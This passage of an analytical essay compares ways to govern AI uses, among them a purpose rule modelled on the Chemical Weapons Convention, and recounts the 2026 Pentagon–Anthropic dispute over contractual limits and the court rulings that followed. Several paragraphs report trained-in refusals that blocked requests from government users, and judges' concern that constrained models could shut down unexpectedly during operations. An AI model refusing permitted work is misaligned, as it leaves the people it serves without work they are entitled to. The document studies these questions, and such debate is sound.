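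Of all the candidates, this rule comes closest to suiting a general-purpose model. It requires no defined weapon, it covers inventions nobody has thought of, and it applies to private people, because governments that join must make violations a crime. The condition about types and quantities is particularly useful because inspectors can check which chemicals a site holds and how much, even though they can't observe intent directly. For example, a month's supply of chlorine is consistent with running a waterworks, but filling artillery shells is not.

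Some of this would carry over to AI. A rule could forbid developers from knowingly serving listed purposes and require them to look for patterns of use that don't fit the user's stated purpose. For example, one letter in the style of a bank could be for a novel or a training course, but five thousand such letters, each with a different pensioner's name and the same account number, are hard to reconcile with either.

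Counting helps much less when one answer is enough to do harm. A terrorist may need to get a method for making a pathogen only once and can then copy it for free, whereas chlorine has to be obtained and gets used up. Under the Convention's stricter rules for its most dangerous chemicals, a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The equivalent for AI would be to give only vetted laboratories access to a few dangerous abilities, whatever purpose anyone else claims. That rule would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

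A broad purpose test can also cover offences too minor for it. Carol Anne Bond smeared irritant chemicals on the car door and doorknob of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burnt her thumb slightly. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Convention. In 2014 the US Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it doubted that Congress had meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case. If a law for AI forbade every harmful purpose, prosecutors might bring similar cases over outputs as minor as a poem written to insult someone.

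### Comparing the candidates

The table shows who decides under each arrangement. The last row is hypothetical and applies the Convention's approach to AI. The FRONTIER row is based on its July text.

| Candidate | Who decides | When | Test | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' rules | The company | Before release and at each request | Its own policies | Can decline requests, close accounts, withhold a model |
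| EU AI Act | The company, then the Commission | Throughout the model's life | Listed bans and systemic risk | Can order restriction or recall |
| MONITOR | A federal regulator, with outside verifiers | Before release | Approval requirements | Can withhold approval |
| SAFE AI | The Commerce Department | Before release or internal use | Government safety standards | Can block a model |
| FRONTIER | The Commerce Secretary, with outside verifiers | When danger is imminent | Catastrophic risk | Can suspend a model temporarily |
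| Criminal law | Prosecutors and courts | Usually after the harm | The offender's act and intent | Can imprison people |
| Civil liability | Courts | After the harm | Defect or carelessness | Mostly damages |
| Purpose rule | Legislators, then a regulator | Before and during use | Purpose, type and quantity | Can forbid uses and limit access |

Prior approval looks like the best way to keep AI models from helping with biological weapons. The harm might be irreversible, a regulator can have access to classified information about real plots, and there are few enough frontier models for officials to examine each one. Prior approval would probably work poorly against fraud. A regulator can't reject a model just for writing letters well, and no official could read a billion requests a day. Only the developer, or a deployer that sees the requests, can act in time.

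Legislators, rather than developers, could decide what counts as wrong by listing the purposes that models may not knowingly serve, based on existing crimes. Developers would have to build safeguards that enforce the list, outside testers would measure how often the safeguards fail, and a regulator would set an acceptable failure rate for each kind of harm. A public official would then have formally accepted the remaining risk, as the acquisition executive does for a weapon. The acceptable rate could be much higher for fraud than for pathogens, because wrongly refusing to write a bank's own letter also does harm.

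Much intended harm would stay off such a list, including most eviction notices and newspaper exposés. A model that drafts an eviction notice has only the landlord's account, but if the landlord has lied about unpaid rent, the tenant can say so to a judge, who will hear from both of them.

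## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over lawful uses

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, took the view that a general-purpose AI model in military hands needs no further limits from its maker, because an army has commanders and lawyers to judge the harm it intends. Anthropic, which supplied the department with the model Claude, wanted to keep two limits in the contract. Two courts have since ruled on the department's response, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

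### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months. A version for national security users, Claude Gov, followed in March 2025, and that July the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

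The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit wrote that autonomous warfare could involve Claude classifying an object as a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike.

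In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract to buy AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, were meanwhile exchanging draft terms by email. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats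 are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, under two statutes. By 6 March the department's chief information officer had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives this designation to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments.

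### What Anthropic could enforce

District Judge Rita Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company can't see what the department's staff ask Claude, and it can't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives requests a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If a headquarters had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told the company.

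The limits would still have had some force. If a commander had asked whether Claude could run a drone without supervision, military lawyers would presumably have said that the contract forbade it. "All lawful uses" is no easier for an outsider to check than those limits, since under either wording the department would have decided for itself, at least at first, whether a particular use was allowed.

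The restrictions Anthropic trains into a model are different because they stay with the model wherever it is used. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and also trains it to follow general principles. It added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even negligently.

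The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic could not make the department obey the contract but could supply a model that declined some requests. A refusal is more worrying for a commander than a contractual restriction, because staff can read the contract beforehand and plan around it, whereas a refusal might come in the middle of an operation.

### Two kinds of reason

Anthropic's main stated reason for the limit on autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess how the department runs operations. A shell maker might similarly warn an army not to fire a shell that has been lying in the desert sun.

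Engineers could test a claim like this by measuring how often Claude mistakes a harvester for a tank, and a later model might do well enough that the objection no longer applies. But the claim alone doesn't show that the maker should decide. Under Directive 3000.09, the department already has tests for autonomous weapons and senior officials who approve them, so it could fairly have asked Anthropic for its evidence and left the decision to those officials.

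Anthropic could answer that it knows of weaknesses the department's testers might not think to look for. It could also say that no company has to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The second answer is stronger, because Anthropic could simply tell the testers about the weaknesses it knows of.

On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose the law lets an analyst compile a file on a person from public posts, property records and data sold by brokers, and that each file takes an hour. Files on a million people would keep 500 analysts busy for a year, so hardly anyone would have seen a need to forbid the project. A model might finish it in days. If each file is lawful, the whole collection may be lawful too, even though legislators never considered one that large.

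Better engineering would not remove this objection, because a more accurate model would only compile better files. The argument is about what the law ought to forbid, as it was with blinding lasers. Governments settled that argument by treaty, while Anthropic was trying to fill a gap in the law through a contract with one customer, the Pentagon.

Anthropic's reliability concerns extended to surveillance, where it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also had moral and political reasons for both limits. It told the court that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such reasons can explain why a company turns down work, but a department that doesn't share the company's values has little reason to accept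 the limits.

### The department's case

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding, and a commander who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial. Anthropic's executives answer to none of them for a military decision. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Existing practice with weapons supports his position, since artillery units don't ask the maker of the M795 shell for permission to fire at a particular target. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can amend it after a debate that includes people who disagree with Anthropic.

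Operations also need certainty. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles has no time to call a supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. That fairly answers the charge that it wanted to approve operations in general, but a company that grants exceptions on request does make the decision whenever one is needed.

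The department also cited an Anthropic executive's conversation with a software supplier, in which the executive raised Claude's use in a real operation. Michael understood the executive to be questioning whether that use was proper. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless thought that the disagreement over what the contract allowed had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

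Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, made a similar argument after the district court's ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would grow with the number of suppliers. If ten companies provided parts of a targeting system and each had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to check ten contracts before using the system in a new way.

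Hegseth himself weakened the charge of a veto when he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Amodei had also offered to help the department switch suppliers. A supplier that the customer can replace controls only its own product, a little like the red card holder in an EU operation, whose veto covers only one country's forces. However, a red card holder acts for a government with its own legal obligations. Replacing a model also takes time, and Hegseth allowed up to six months for it, during which the department would still depend on a company it said it couldn't trust.

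It is also unclear how much the department wanted to do either of the forbidden things. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military also said humans make the final decisions when it uses AI in that conflict. Anthropic could reasonably ask what the department would lose by committing to this in a contract. The department could reply that it can't foresee every war, and that a concession to one supplier would encourage others to ask for their own limits.

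The argument from accountability has a weakness that also affects weapons reviews. The department's own lawyers will normally decide what "lawful" means in practice, in opinions that outsiders rarely see. Congress and the courts can correct a mistaken opinion only if they learn of it. This is a good reason to make the department show Congress more of its legal reasoning, but a weaker reason to rely on Anthropic, which would not have known how the department was using Claude either.

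### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth's two designations rested on separate laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate the information technology that agencies use.

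Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August, after provisionally blocking the government's measures in March. She read section 3252 as aimed at adversaries' hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, so it did not cover a supplier that openly argues about a contract. By then the department had stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and had conceded that the model was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install a new one.

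She also found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. On 2 March Michael had described the company in a memorandum as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that they were "very close here". The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it while he was negotiating with the company.

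The appeals court had been less receptive, refusing on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. In June the department rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider, MLex reported.

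On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 act. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

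The majority's fear that Claude would stop when it shouldn't is a concern about reliability, as is Anthropic's fear that it would attack when it shouldn't. Testers could try to measure both, though rare failures would be hard to find. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity makes it harder to rule out an unexpected refusal, but also to show that the model is fit to choose targets.

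The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

| | District court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Whose sabotage counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Did the facts fit the statute? | No | Yes |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
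| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after prompt notice |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down or blocked | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

Both courts could be right about the statutes, since "any person" covers more people than "an adversary". Their views of the department's motive are harder to reconcile, though part of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Lin also had to rule on the president's government-wide ban and on Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's measure, and neither measure looks much like an ordinary choice of supplier.

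Frazier criticised the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The concern is serious, because nearly every supplier could in theory manipulate its product. A supporter of the ruling could answer that the statute still requires the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

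The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### What the courts did not decide

Neither court decided whether it would be lawful to use Claude for autonomous warfare or for the mass surveillance of Americans. They were reviewing the government's treatment of a supplier, and no one had asked them to judge a particular weapon or surveillance programme. A court could hardly answer the question about weapons in general terms, because an autonomous system that shoots down missiles over open sea raises different legal problems from one that hunts for people in a town. The legality of surveillance would depend on whose data the department collected,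 how it got them and what it did with them.

The rulings also don't settle whether Claude is reliable enough for either use. Lin accepted as undisputed that Anthropic believed it wasn't, but she didn't need to decide whether that belief was correct, or whether Hegseth could have used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits.

Both courts allow the department to buy AI from whomever it likes. Lin stressed this point, and her orders do not require the department to use Claude. The appeals court let it exclude Anthropic altogether. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove the limits, so the company can insist on its terms, though it may lose the contract. The courts disagree mainly about what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

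Neither case challenged the January memorandum, so the department can keep demanding "any lawful use" from other suppliers. If a company accepts the clause without adding its own limits, the department's commanders and lawyers decide whether to allow either disputed use, under whatever law Congress has written.
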